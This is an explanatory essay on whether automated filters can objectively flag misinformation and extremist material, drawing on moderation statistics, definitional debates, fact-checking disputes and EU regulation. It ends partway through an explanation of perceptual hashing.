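# Can Automated Filters Objectively Flag Misinformation and Extremist Material, and What Changes When Humans Review the Results?

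## What a content filter does and what it would mean for one to be objective

Content moderation is the work of deciding which posts an online platform will carry and how widely it will show them. Software does most of this work on large platforms. A content filter is a program that scores or matches posts against a rule so that the platform can remove them, label them, show them to fewer people, or send them to a person for a decision. Flagging a post means marking it as probably breaking a rule, whatever happens to it afterwards.

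Filters look for many things, including spam, nudity, fraud and pirated music, but misinformation and extremist material are among the hardest to identify. Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not the person sharing it means to deceive. Extremist material is content that promotes, incites or supports terrorism or violent extremism, as defined in a law or a company's written rules. Judging either one often requires information outside the file, such as whether a claim is true or why somebody posted a picture.

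### How software came to do most of the checking

Automated moderation is older than social media. In *Algorithmic content moderation* (2020), Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach trace it to Usenet, a network of discussion groups where users experimented with automatic filters to fight spam and accidentally released one in 1993. Lists of banned words caught innocent words that contained rude ones, and people soon learned to evade the lists by changing their spelling.

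Companies then focused on finding copies. In 2007, YouTube announced Content ID, which checks uploads against files from copyright holders. In 2009, Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, which finds known images of child sexual abuse, according to *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025). In late 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database for finding copies of terrorist photos and videos.

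Copy-finding cannot catch a post that nobody has seen before. Bickert and Fishman (2017), in *Hard Questions*, described Facebook's early experiments with analysing text it had already removed for praising groups such as Islamic State (ISIS) and Al Qaeda, so that a model could learn to find similar posts. A year later Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told US senators that, of the ISIS and Al Qaeda content the company removed, AI had flagged 99 percent before any person saw it. In 2020 the pandemic reduced the number of reviewers at work while people were spending more time online, and platforms came to rely more on software. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argued at the time that this expansion should be temporary, but in 2026 it called automation the new norm.

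The newest tool is the large language model (LLM), a general text model that can check a post against a written policy. By January 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had begun using LLMs for a second opinion before some removals. Meta (2026) has since announced that it will move to "more advanced AI systems" across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside review firms.

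The usual explanation for all this is volume, and the figures support it. Meta's *How technology detects violations* reports that people post billions of items a day on Facebook and Instagram, and its *Detecting violations* puts the number of reviewers at a little over 15,000. If all of them worked an eight-hour shift on the same day, and people posted only two billion items, the reviewers would have about a fifth of a second for each. APP's *TikTok removes 184 mln videos globally, 22.5 mln in Pakistan* (2026) reports that TikTok removed 184 million videos between January and March 2026, about 0.5% of uploads. That implies about 37 billion uploads in the quarter, or 400 million a day. Reviewing each one for thirty seconds would take more than 400,000 people working eight-hour shifts every day.

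TikTok removed about two million videos a day. A little over 2,000 people could look at each of those for thirty seconds, though breaks, different languages and flagged videos that turn out to be harmless would raise the number needed. So while there are too many uploads for people to search, volume alone doesn't prevent people from confirming each removal. The case for automating that step rests more on cost and speed. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, users tried to upload versions of the video to Facebook at least 1.5 million times in 24 hours. Software blocked about 1.2 million of those attempts, as Gorwa and colleagues recount. Those copies would have kept spreading while they waited for a reviewer.

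### One post, from upload to appeal

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of an armed man waving an ISIS flag. Software first computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the file, and compares it with a bank of hashes from files that reviewers have already judged to break the rules. Platforms generally use hashes that reflect visible features such as shapes and corners, so that a cropped or recoloured copy still has a hash similar to the original's. If the photograph matches, the platform can block it before anyone sees it.

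That tolerance for small changes can cause false matches. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes three nearly identical images. The first carries a misleading headline about public health. The second is a screenshot of the first with a computer's menu bar along the top, and the filter should catch it too. The third has two small wording changes that make the headline true. A person sees the difference at once, but a filter loose enough to match the screenshot may also flag the corrected headline.

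If the photograph is new, it goes to a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples. The classifier scores each post for belonging to a category, such as "support for terrorism". People supply the labels, so the classifier learns to reproduce patterns in their judgments. An LLM may also score the post, or replace the classifier, using the text of the policy.

A score is only a prediction, which a separate system at Meta uses to determine whether to delete the post, show it to fewer people or send it to a reviewer. The action depends on thresholds, the cut-off scores that the company sets. For example (the numbers are invented), a photograph scoring 0.97 might be deleted immediately, one scoring 0.70 might go to a reviewer, and one scoring 0.20 would stay up.

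The photograph of the man with the flag could well fall in the middle. Bickert and Fishman used this picture to explain why Facebook still needed people, because it might be recruiting material or might illustrate a news story. Such posts join a queue for human review, along with some that users have reported. Meta orders its queue by how much harm a post could do, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. The reviewer decides what happens to the photograph. That decision also becomes a training example for the next version of the model, so a mistake can affect how the model classifies later posts.

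Finally, the user can appeal. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) makes this a legal right. Platforms there have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users challenged through the platforms' own complaint systems, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). This figure doesn't show how often platforms err overall, since people mostly appeal when they think they have a case. Each platform is also reviewing its own decisions. Outside settlement bodies, which handled only about 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

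It is hard to establish how many posts go through this whole process without human review. The DSA requires platforms to file a record of each moderation decision. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* lists 3.8 billion decisions for a recent six-month period, 43% of them fully automated, but that total includes online shops as well as social media. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared the records for late 2025 with the summary reports that the same companies publish. In the records, TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none that way, but reported extensive automation in their summaries. X marked nearly all of its decisions as manual, yet according to its records it made them on the day the posts appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues call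 implausible.

### Counting the mistakes

A filter can flag a permitted post, which is a false positive, or miss a post that breaks the rule, which is a false negative. The counts below are from an invented example in which a filter has checked 10,000 posts.

| | Breaks the rule | Permitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 20 (false positives) | 80 |
| Not flagged | 40 (false negatives) | 9,880 | 9,920 |
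| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all posts that break the rule, here 1%. Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rule, here 60 out of 80, or 75%. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the filter flags, here 60 out of 100, or 60%. The filter flags posts that score above a threshold. Raising the threshold would clear some of the 20 wrongly flagged posts but miss some of the 60 correctly flagged ones. Lowering it would catch more rule-breaking posts but also flag more acceptable ones.

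Another measure is accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right. Accuracy here is 99.4%, slightly above the 99% that a filter would score by flagging nothing, because only 1% of posts break the rule.

In the figures that Trujillo and colleagues collected, Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.00, a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.52 for the second half of 2025. Taken at face value, these figures mean that nearly every verdict was right, yet the software missed about half of the violating material. YouTube reported an accuracy of 0.99 for users' videos alongside a recall of 0.0015, which is hard to interpret. Trujillo and colleagues found faults in the filings of all eight platforms they examined and advise caution with the data.

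Zuckerberg's 99 percent is the share of removed posts that software found before any person did, so it measures neither precision nor recall. It could stay at 99 percent even if Facebook were missing half the terrorist posts on the site or also deleting thousands of news photographs.

### Three meanings of "objective"

Every figure in the table depends on somebody having sorted the posts into the right columns. Calling that sorting "objective" is ambiguous, because people use the word for three different properties. Consistency means the same post gets the same verdict every time. Judge-independence means competent judges with different politics reach the same verdict. Correctness means the verdict matches the facts, or the rule as written.

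Copy-matching's main strength is consistency, but consistency doesn't guarantee correct decisions, as a case from Colombia shows. In September 2020, a Facebook user posted a cartoon that resembled the crest of Colombia's national police, with three officers beating a figure on the ground. Meta wrongly added the image to one of the banks its software uses to find copies. In January 2022, the software removed the user's post, and it also removed other people's copies. Although 98% of the 215 users who appealed won, the image stayed in the bank until the case reached the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions. Meta then accepted that the cartoon had never broken its rules.

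The matching was consistently wrong, and that consistency caused much of the harm, since without the bank one reviewer's mistake would have removed only one post. The Oversight Board was troubled to learn that Meta did not measure how accurate its banks were for each policy. According to Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, the company later began testing a sweep that uses successful appeals to find images that should not be in the banks.

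The cartoon was an easy case in one respect, because almost everyone agreed once they looked again. The man with the flag would be a harder case if some readers took his caption for reporting and others took it for admiration. A platform could get its judges to agree by writing a cruder rule that leaves out the question they would argue about, such as one that removes every image of an ISIS flag, whatever the caption. Reviewers of any politics could apply that rule identically, and a filter that followed it would be correct by the rule as written, but it would also delete news photographs.

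Judges of every political view may share a mistaken belief about a fact, or they may disagree bitterly about a factual claim that the evidence settles. Disagreement is therefore a reason to doubt a verdict, but it does not prove the verdict wrong.

The standard of correctness is usually a company's own rules. The European Commission found that in the first half of 2025, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions in the European Union to enforce their own terms rather than to remove content reported as illegal. Social Media Today reported TikTok's announcement that 97.6% of its automated decisions in the region had been "confirmed as correct", but that figure measures how well the software followed TikTok's rules. A filter could score 100% on such a test and still favour one political side if the rules did.

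Better software is still measured against human judgement. In 2018 Facebook explained that it removed some terrorist posts automatically when its tool's confidence was high enough to suggest it would be more accurate than reviewers. Gorwa and colleagues found this strange, since those specialist reviewers would be expected to supply the right answers in the first place. The claim could make sense if a model trained on many people's verdicts agrees with their collective judgement more often than any one tired reviewer does, as it may. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the company also compares its newer systems' decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and deploys a system only once it has consistently done better than existing methods. This is a reasonable way to catch careless errors, but if the most experienced reviewers share a blind spot, a model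 that has it too will pass.

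## Defining misinformation

Before any software runs, the people who write a platform's rule against misinformation have to decide whether it covers only false claims or misleading ones as well, whether the poster's intent matters, and whether a post must threaten harm. They also have to decide whose account of the facts to accept and how to treat claims that nobody can check yet.

Governments and researchers define misinformation differently. The UK government limits it to false information that people spread inadvertently, according to *The role of AI in addressing misinformation on social media platforms*, a report by the CDEI, a former official advisory body on data and AI. This definition excludes deliberate lies, which the government calls disinformation, and true stories that mislead. Sacha Altay and colleagues surveyed 150 academic experts on misinformation in 2023 and found that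 most would include misleading information as well as false information, but that they disagreed about intent. Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2024) point out in *Defining Misinformation* that a false post isn't always a problem. Platforms don't need a policy on posts that give the wrong date for a concert, for example.

The choice of definition also changes what researchers find. Altay, Berriche and Acerbi dispute the popular finding that falsehoods travel faster than the truth, and argue that such results depend on how researchers define the two.

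### The European Union's wording

Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok have signed the European Union's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025). Signing is voluntary, but a company can cite its participation as evidence that it meets its duties under the Digital Services Act (DSA), according to Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues (2026) in *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media*.

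The Code defines disinformation as "false or misleading" content that people spread "with an intention to deceive or secure economic or political gain" and that "may cause public harm". Misinformation is false or misleading content that people share without harmful intent, such as a rumour passed on to relatives in good faith. The Code also uses "Disinformation", with a capital letter, to cover both, as well as foreign interference and covert influence campaigns.

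Most of those words call for judgement. "False" is the easiest to apply, since it requires comparing a claim with the evidence. "Misleading" depends on what readers will conclude, which may go well beyond what the post states. The 2018 version of the Code used the phrase "verifiably false or misleading", as the European Audiovisual Observatory reported at the time. The present definition omits "verifiably" and so gives less guidance about claims that nobody can yet confirm or refute.

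Intent is even harder to determine. Amarasinghe and colleagues needed a definition that professional fact-checkers could apply to thousands of posts, and they left intent out because content alone rarely reveals whether somebody meant to deceive. An investigator would also want evidence about the poster's goals, incentives, past behaviour and links to other accounts. A trial can sometimes produce such evidence, as when a US federal court found that tobacco companies had deceived the public for decades about the dangers of smoking. A filter usually has only the post and some data about the account.

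The phrase about economic gain probably makes the definition broader than its drafters intended. A newspaper that puts a misleading headline on an accurate story to attract readers, and so advertising revenue, is arguably spreading misleading content for economic gain. If the story is about a vaccine, the headline may also cause public harm, which would make it disinformation under a literal reading of the definition.

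Harm also depends on circumstances. Companies in the CDEI's discussions said that it varied with who was likely to see a post, whether reliable information was available in the same place, and how quickly the post could spread. A filter has to predict some of this. The word "may" sets a low threshold, since many false statements about health or elections could conceivably hurt somebody. In its guidance on the Code, the European Commission asked companies to act on honest mistakes only where there is significant public harm, and with safeguards for free speech.

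Finally, a footnote excludes misleading advertising, reporting errors, satire, parody and "clearly identified partisan news and commentary". These exclusions protect a lot of ordinary speech, but applying them requires judgment. A satirical article may not look like satire in a screenshot that omits the website's name, and many partisan outlets do not identify themselves as partisan.

### One headline under three rules

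In early 2021 the *Chicago Tribune* ran a story headlined "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine". The headline added that the CDC, the US public-health agency, was investigating why. CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* quotes it as an example of accurate content that still misleads. Here is how three possible rules would classify the headline.

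| Rule | What the judge has to find out | Verdict on the headline |
|---|---|---|
| Flag claims that are false | Did the doctor die two weeks after the injection, and was the CDC investigating? | Stays up |
| Flag claims that contradict the health authorities | What have the authorities concluded? | Stays up, because the CDC was still investigating |
| Flag posts that are likely to give readers a false belief | What will readers conclude, and is that conclusion false? | Probably flagged |

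The second rule resembles one that YouTube announced in October 2020. According to First Draft's *AI won’t solve the problem of moderating audiovisual media*, YouTube promised to remove videos about COVID-19 vaccines that contradicted the consensus of local health authorities or the World Health Organization (WHO). Under such a rule, moderators don't have to evaluate medical evidence themselves. The rule would catch a user who shared the *Tribune* story with the comment "vaccines kill more people than they save", but not the story itself.

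Somebody has to decide what readers will take from the story before the third rule can catch it. Readers might conclude that the vaccine killed this particular man, which nobody knew at the time, or that the vaccine was more dangerous than the disease, which was false for adults in general however he died. The article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain, so somebody who read it through was less likely to be misled than somebody who saw only the headline. Two careful judges could agree on every fact in the case and still disagree about whether the rule applies.

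A list of banned claims has the same difficulty. From February 2021, Facebook removed posts claiming that vaccines were toxic or dangerous. The *Tribune*'s headline makes that claim only if implying something counts as claiming it.

### How much a narrow rule leaves out

Far more people saw the *Tribune*'s story than saw all the vaccine posts fact-checkers had flagged. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand found this in a 2024 study in *Science*, in which they tried to measure how much each kind of content had put Americans off vaccination.

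MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes experiments in which researchers showed thousands of people headlines from 130 stories about vaccines and tested how each affected their intention to get vaccinated. Some of the stories were known misinformation and others came from mainstream outlets. A separate group rated the headlines for qualities such as plausibility and political leaning. The best predictor of a fall in intention was how strongly a headline suggested that the vaccine was bad for a person's health. Both true and false headlines could have this effect.

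Allen and colleagues then used crowd ratings and language-processing software to predict the effect of each of the 13,206 vaccine links that were widely viewed on Facebook in the first three months of the rollout. They combined each prediction with the number of people who had seen the link.

The links drew 2.7 billion views. Those that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation drew 8.7 million, or 0.3%, while the *Tribune*'s story alone drew 54.9 million. Flagged misinformation did more damage per view, but unflagged content had a larger total effect because it was viewed far more often. According to CIDRAP, unflagged vaccine-sceptical content lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 2.28 percentage points per Facebook user, compared with 0.05 points for flagged content. The first figure is about 46 times the second, the ratio that Allen and colleagues report. In an exploratory calculation,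 they estimated that up to 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated if nobody had seen the unflagged material.

These are estimates of what people intended to do, which a model extended from 130 headlines to 13,000 links. The 46-fold difference is also not a comparison between lies and misleading truths, for two reasons. First, Facebook showed posts to fewer people once fact-checkers had rated them false, as Rosen (2020) explained in *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation*, and it deleted others outright. Some of the flagged posts may therefore have had a small audience because flagging worked. Second, the unflagged group probably contains some falsehoods that no fact-checker reviewed, and it may contain fair reporting of real side effects, which could also make readers hesitate. Still, only very large errors could reverse a difference of this size.

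The result creates a dilemma for anyone writing a rule. Flagged posts account for about 2% of the combined effect (0.05 out of 2.33 points). A rule against provable falsehood would cover somewhat more, since fact-checkers miss things, but most of the effect would remain even if a filter enforced the rule perfectly. Sander van der Linden, a psychologist at Cambridge, made a similar point on Undark's *Is the Misinformation Crisis Overblown?* (2024), saying that the problem "widens significantly" once the definition includes claims that have a kernel of truth but appear out of context or rest on bad logic. A broader definition also requires more judgement. A platform that flagged the *Tribune*, for example, would penalise a respectable newspaper for an accurate sentence.

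In Scientific American's *Combating Misinformation Runs Deeper Than Swatting Away 'Fake News'*, Allen and Rand write that researchers who study obviously false claims avoid accusations of bias but miss most of the problem, while those who study misleading content invite such accusations. They suggest defining "misleading" more exactly by running experiments to measure how content changes people's beliefs. This would be a real improvement on a moderator's guess about readers, but it would still require a standard. An experiment can show that a headline raised people's estimate of a vaccine's risk, but somebody has to supply the true risk before anyone can call the change an error.

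A platform can ease the dilemma by attaching lighter penalties to the broader rule. Facebook did something similar during the pandemic, deleting claims on its list of falsehoods and leaving others to outside fact-checkers, whose verdict led to a warning label and a smaller audience. A mistaken label does less damage than a mistaken deletion, so a platform can reasonably act on less certain judgements when it is only adding a label.

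### When the authority changes its view

On 8 February 2021, after consulting the WHO and other health organisations, Facebook extended its list of banned claims. Rosen's examples included the claims that vaccines cause autism, that catching the disease is safer than getting the vaccine, and that COVID-19 is "man-made or manufactured". Facebook could remove accounts that repeatedly shared such claims.

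On 26 May, three and a half months later, Facebook announced that it would no longer remove the claim that the virus was man-made, citing "ongoing investigations into the origin of COVID-19" and further consultation with public-health experts. The announcement came as President Biden ordered his government to investigate the virus's origin, according to Reuters' *Facebook no longer banning posts calling coronavirus 'man-made'* (2021). Morris (2021), in *Facebook will no longer remove claims that COVID-19 is man-made*, linked the change to questions about the origin, which had become more prominent that week.

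The reversal meant that Facebook had listed an open question as a settled falsehood, not that the claim was true. If a user posted in March that scientists had made the virus, a filter that deleted the post was correct under the rule at the time but would have been wrong under the June rule. Facebook was in no position to know whether the post was actually false. Verdicts collected from that period therefore need dates, or a model trained on them will keep enforcing a rule that the company has abandoned.

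Facebook had reasons to defer to the health authorities. Its staff had no special knowledge of virology, false claims about a pandemic can do harm before the science is settled, and outsiders can at least check a rule tied to a named public body. But health authorities also change their positions. First Draft reports that the WHO at first said face masks did not protect the wearer, when protective equipment was scarce, and reversed its position only much later. A rule against contradicting the WHO would have penalised people who correctly said before then that masks did protect the wearer.

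A committee of the US National Academies, which advises the government on science, used an early working definition of science misinformation as information that counters the scientific consensus. The committee's chair, Kasisomayajula Viswanath, told the Pulitzer Center that this raised the questions of when something counts as a consensus and when it is legitimate to dissent. *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025), the committee's finished report, refers instead to the weight of accepted scientific evidence at the time. Limiting the standard to the evidence at the time is more honest, since a claim judged to be misinformation today may turn out to be true. The definition doesn't settle what a platform should do when the evidence is thin, as it was about the origin of the virus.

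One answer is to use more labels than "true" and "false". The fact-checkers who worked with Amarasinghe and colleagues had nine, including "unverifiable" and "borderline", which was for posts that support a misleading story without containing an outright falsehood. If Facebook had treated the man-made claim as unverifiable, it could have added a note that investigators had not settled the question, and it would not have had to reverse its decision in May.

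### Why "biased" is harder to define than "false"

A claim can be judged false by comparing it with the facts. There is no similar reference for judging whether coverage is biased, because the comparison is with hypothetical coverage by a fair-minded person.

In Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024), Allen said that the most popular story on Facebook in the run-up to the 2020 US election concerned military ballots found in the trash, most of them votes for Donald Trump. The story was real, but the headline did not mention that there were nine ballots, seven of them for Trump. Adding the number would fix the headline but would not settle how much attention nine ballots deserved. Two editors could disagree about that without either making a factual mistake. One might think the ballots trivial in an election with more than 150 million votes, while the other might think that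 throwing away any number of soldiers' ballots is a scandal.

A rule against bias would need a baseline for judging which editor was right, and the obvious candidates lead to different judgments. If news should reflect how often things happen, there should be almost no stories about plane crashes or rare reactions to vaccines, but unusual events are much of what people want from the news. Giving each side equal space would give a fringe theory as much coverage as a well-supported one. Importance is a more appealing baseline, but people disagree about what is important largely because of the same differences in values that started the political argument.

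Bias may also be invisible in any single post. Suppose an outlet accurately reports every death that follows a vaccination but never reports the deaths that vaccines prevent. Its readers would end up with a badly distorted picture, but a filter that scores posts one at a time would miss the bias because every article would pass a fact-check.

Watts argues that researchers have neglected the danger of information that is "merely biased", and the vaccine study supports him. However, the study avoided the problem of a baseline by measuring the fall in vaccination intentions. That measure shows which content had an effect that public-health officials would regret, but not whether the content was slanted, because a fair article about a real side effect might lower intentions too.

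The people who choose the baseline have political views of their own and may not notice how those views influence their choice. In an interview for Nautilus' *What Is Misinformation Doing to Us?*, the philosopher Dan Williams observed that motivated reasoning, or reasoning towards the conclusion one wants, never feels like motivated reasoning to the person doing it. The EU Code avoided most of this problem by excluding openly partisan news and commentary from its definition.

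### The dispute over whether fact-checking can be objective

Most platforms that act on misinformation have relied at some point on fact-checkers, the journalists and researchers who investigate claims and publish verdicts. In March 2020, Facebook put warnings on about 40 million posts based on about 4,000 fact-checking articles, using software that looked for copies of each debunked story. Each article led to warnings on an average of about 10,000 posts, so its accuracy matters a good deal.

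Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, argued that fact-checkers claim more certainty than their methods can support. They objected that fact-checkers treat a statement containing several facts as a single fact, and that they rate predictions as accurate or inaccurate before the events have happened. They attributed these practices to a naive assumption that facts are never ambiguous, and that a politician who disagrees with the fact-checker must therefore be lying.

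On 28 July 2025 Trump said that he had stopped six wars and was averaging about one a month. PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation, rated this "mostly false", and an opinion piece from AEI, a US think tank, objected that the rating was only a difference of opinion. Trump's statement contains at least three claims. The arithmetic is correct, since he had been in office for six months. A reporter can check whether fighting had stopped in each of the six places. Whether Trump was responsible depends on what would have happened without him, so the objection is more reasonable there. A single rating for the whole statement hides which part is wrong, but a fact-checker who rated each claim separately could reach a firm verdict on some of them.

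Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that Uscinski and Butler took some of their examples from organisations that did not check facts regularly or consistently, and that they generalised from anecdotes without counting anything. She presented a study in which fact-checkers were highly consistent, and argued that their work would remain important as long as politicians kept deceiving people in unambiguous ways.

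Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, replied to Amazeen that agreement among fact-checkers does not establish accuracy. They might all have access to the truth, or they might share the same political biases. He also complained that Amazeen had ignored the difference between facts that people can verify and claims about the future or about causation.

Uscinski's logic is sound, but shared politics cannot explain a verdict that people with opposing politics also reach. His objection is therefore a reason to compare fact-checkers' verdicts with those of a more politically varied group, and it would be much weaker if the verdicts agreed. He also offers no evidence, in the argument as stated, that bias is the better explanation.

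Fact-checkers have adopted rules that address some of the criticism. Graves and Amazeen (2019), in *Fact-Checking as Idea and Practice in Journalism*, found that most organisations try to stick to discrete factual statements, choose claims from across the political spectrum, and publish their evidence so readers can retrace the reasoning. They also rely on recognised authorities, usually official or academic sources, so they face the same difficulty Facebook had with the origin of the virus. Many rate claims on a scale, although some refuse to because they consider ratings simplistic.

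Williams (2022) made a broader objection in *The focus on misinformation leads to a profound misunderstanding*, arguing that concentrating on misinformation distracts people from more important ways in which information misleads. He described a marketplace in which pundits compete to supply social groups with justifications for what they already believe. Much of what they supply is true but carefully chosen. He has since argued that there cannot be a science of misleading content. Researchers can identify misinformation if they define it narrowly as fabricated news, but there is little of it. A definition that includes anything misleading covers so much political speech, journalism and even academic work that no expert can measure it from a neutral position. In his newsletter, Conspicuous Cognition, he has objected that experts who police misinformation assume their own institutions are free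 of it.

This is the same dilemma as in the vaccine study, but with a more pessimistic conclusion. Allen and Rand accept that people will almost never universally agree on what counts as misinformation, but they think experiments on particular beliefs can still make progress. They seem to be right where a good independent measurement exists, as it does for the risk of dying after a vaccination. It is much less clear how the method would work on a story about whether immigration is good for a country.

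Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2025), in *Why misinformation must not be ignored*, reject the claims that misinformation is too rare to matter and that it has no causal influence on behaviour. Tay, van der Linden and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause*, add that social problems and false beliefs can make each other worse. Both groups argue that misinformation is an important subject, but they leave open whether anyone can define its boundaries.

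Williams doubts general methods for identifying misinformation, but he doesn't deny that people can recognise misleading claims one at a time. In the same newsletter, he describes a vast amount of what Trump and Elon Musk say as false or misleading. His argument is therefore a bigger problem for software than for a human fact-checker, because a classifier has to learn features that misleading posts have in common, and honest posts may share many of them.

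Some claims are still clearly false. Drinking bleach does not cure COVID-19, and the vaccines did not contain microchips. These are factual matters rather than predictions or questions of emphasis, and a competent judge of any political persuasion can reject the false claims. Fact-checkers agree more readily about outright falsehoods than about half-truths. By April 2020, Facebook had removed hundreds of thousands of posts that could lead to imminent physical harm, including the claim about bleach. The dispute over the origin of the virus would have been a bad reason to leave that claim up. A platform can justify removing such claims under the narrowest of the rules above, but it would need a different justification for flagging the *Tribune*.

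## Defining extremist material and matching known copies

Truth matters much less in identifying extremist material than in identifying misinformation. Bomb-making instructions are dangerous because they are accurate, and a recruitment video may contain nothing that a fact-checker could refute. Governments and platforms therefore classify material by the organisation it comes from or supports, what it encourages or helps people to do, or the ideology it promotes. These criteria give different results for some posts. But once a reviewer has classified a file, software can find copies of it far more reliably than it can judge a new file.

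### Lists, actions and ideologies

The simplest rule is to ban material that listed terrorist organisations make or that other people post in support of them. The United Nations, the European Union and the United States each publish such a list, and anybody can check whether a group is on it, whatever they think of the group. Tech Against Terrorism, an initiative that helps companies deal with terrorist material, recommends these lists as a reference point in its guide *Practical tips & advice*, partly because they give a platform's decisions legal backing.

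Lists of organisations leave gaps, however. The man who attacked the Christchurch mosques belonged to no listed organisation, so a rule based only on lists would not have covered his video. Governments decide which groups to list, and they weigh diplomacy and domestic politics as well as violence. A list also does not settle whether a post that names a listed group supports it. A journalist, for example, can hardly report on Afghanistan without naming the Taliban, or on Lebanon without naming Hezbollah.

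A rule about actions covers material that incites violence, recruits people for it or explains how to commit it. The rule applies to lone attackers as well as armies and, in principle, equally to all ideologies. It is easy to apply to a manual for making explosives but much harder to apply to a song about a dead fighter, because somebody has to judge whether the song would encourage anyone to follow his example.

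The UK government's definition of extremism, published in March 2024, is based on ideology. It covers promoting an ideology "based on violence, hatred or intolerance" where the aim is to destroy other people's fundamental rights, to undermine or replace the country's liberal parliamentary democracy, or to create a permissive environment for others to do either. This probably includes a group that campaigns to take the vote away from a religious minority but never calls for violence, which a rule about incitement would miss. The UK definition probably doesn't cover a bomb manual with no political message, although a rule about incitement would.

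There is a reasonable case for considering ideology, because much of the material that draws people towards violence contains no call to violence, and experienced propagandists know how to stop just short of one. But people with different politics will apply the words "intolerance" and "undermine" to different groups, often to each other's. The UK government uses its definition to decide which organisations ministers and officials should meet or fund. The definition creates no criminal offence and gives platforms no instructions, so a group wrongly judged extremist loses its access to government, which is serious but doesn't silence anyone. A filter that deleted posts under the same wording would do more damage with each mistake and would probably make more mistakes.

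### The European Union's definition of terrorist content

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021) is mainly a rule about actions. Since June 2022 it has allowed national authorities to order a platform to take down terrorist content within one hour. It covers material that does any of the following:

- incites people to commit a terrorist offence;
- asks somebody to commit such an offence or contribute to one;
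- asks somebody to take part in a terrorist group;
- teaches people to make or use weapons, or other methods, for a terrorist purpose;
- threatens to commit a terrorist offence.

Incitement can be direct or indirect, "such as by the glorification of terrorist acts", as quoted in the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Regulation on addressing the dissemination of terrorist content online enters into force*. The material must also create a danger that somebody will commit an offence. The regulation does not cover private messages.

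The regulation exempts material that people publish for education, journalism, art or research, or to prevent terrorism, as well as polemical or controversial opinions in public debate. Because the exemption depends on purpose, the same video can be terrorist content on one account and lawful on another, and an official cannot tell which from the file alone. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed people who work with the regulation for *Regulating online terrorist content* (2026). One official described a video that would clearly have counted as terrorist content if a university had not shared it for teaching. Other interviewees warned that some propagandists present their material as journalism, and that terrorist organisations run their own media outlets.

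Most of the experts whom FRA interviewed wanted a clearer definition, including most of the officials who apply it. They had the greatest difficulty with glorification. The EU took the definition's wording from criminal law, where a court has time to hear evidence about what the defendant intended, but an official writing a removal order has only the post and perhaps the account behind it. Some officials said that their national law had no concept of glorification, so they wouldn't know how to apply it. Others found it straightforward only where a post concerned a recognised terrorist group or praised a specific past attack. Although the definition is about actions, officials often rely on a list of organisations to apply it. Some told FRA that they could automatically treat anything produced by or promoting a listed organisation as meeting the definition.

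When the European Court of Human Rights decides whether a statement incites violence, it considers the content, the context, the likely impact, and who was speaking and in what role, according to FRA's summary of its case law. A filter can read the content and some of the context, but it usually has little evidence about the rest.

A minority of officials liked the broad wording because it left room for national circumstances. Several also said the uncertainty made them more careful, so they issued orders only in clear cases and never against political opinions. They may well be right, but according to FRA, nobody had yet challenged a removal order in court at the time of the study, so no judge had checked this. Only a few member states involve courts in issuing the orders.

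In February 2026 the European Commission (2026) said that it would "consider revising" the regulation after evaluating it. InfoEUROPA's *Evaluación Reglamento sobre contenidos terroristas en línea* (2026) dates the evaluation 26 November 2026. Digital Policy Alert's legislative tracker, *European Commission announced revision of Terrorist Content Online Regulation* (2026), lists the revision as still under deliberation, so the 2021 definition remains in force. FRA had recommended that the Commission reconsider the reference to glorification and that platforms with a justified doubt be able to challenge an order before carrying it out.

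Between July 2023 and October 2026, member states issued more than 3,400 removal orders and almost 190,000 referrals, according to The Brussels Times' *EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism* (2026). A referral is a request that the platform check a post against its own terms. As of April 2025, platforms had taken content down after 92% of orders. The regulation gives them almost no grounds for refusing, so that figure measures compliance rather than how accurate the orders were. Referrals are voluntary, but the regulation's safeguards, such as its rules on informing users and restoring posts, don't apply to them. Interviewees told FRA that some platforms remove whatever an authority refers to them because they expect an order if they don't.

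### How software recognises a copy

Most removals don't involve an authority. Platforms find the great majority of terrorist content with their own tools. The most dependable of these is copy-matching, which compares hashes, the short fingerprints that software computes from files.

An exact hash depends on every bit of a file, so changing one pixel changes the hash completely. Two different files therefore almost never share an exact hash, but anyone can avoid a match by saving a picture again at a lower quality.

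A perceptual hash depends on what the picture looks like. Here is a very simple way to compute one:

1. Shrink the picture to a grid of four rows and four columns, and turn it grey.
2. Work out the average brightness of the 16 squares.
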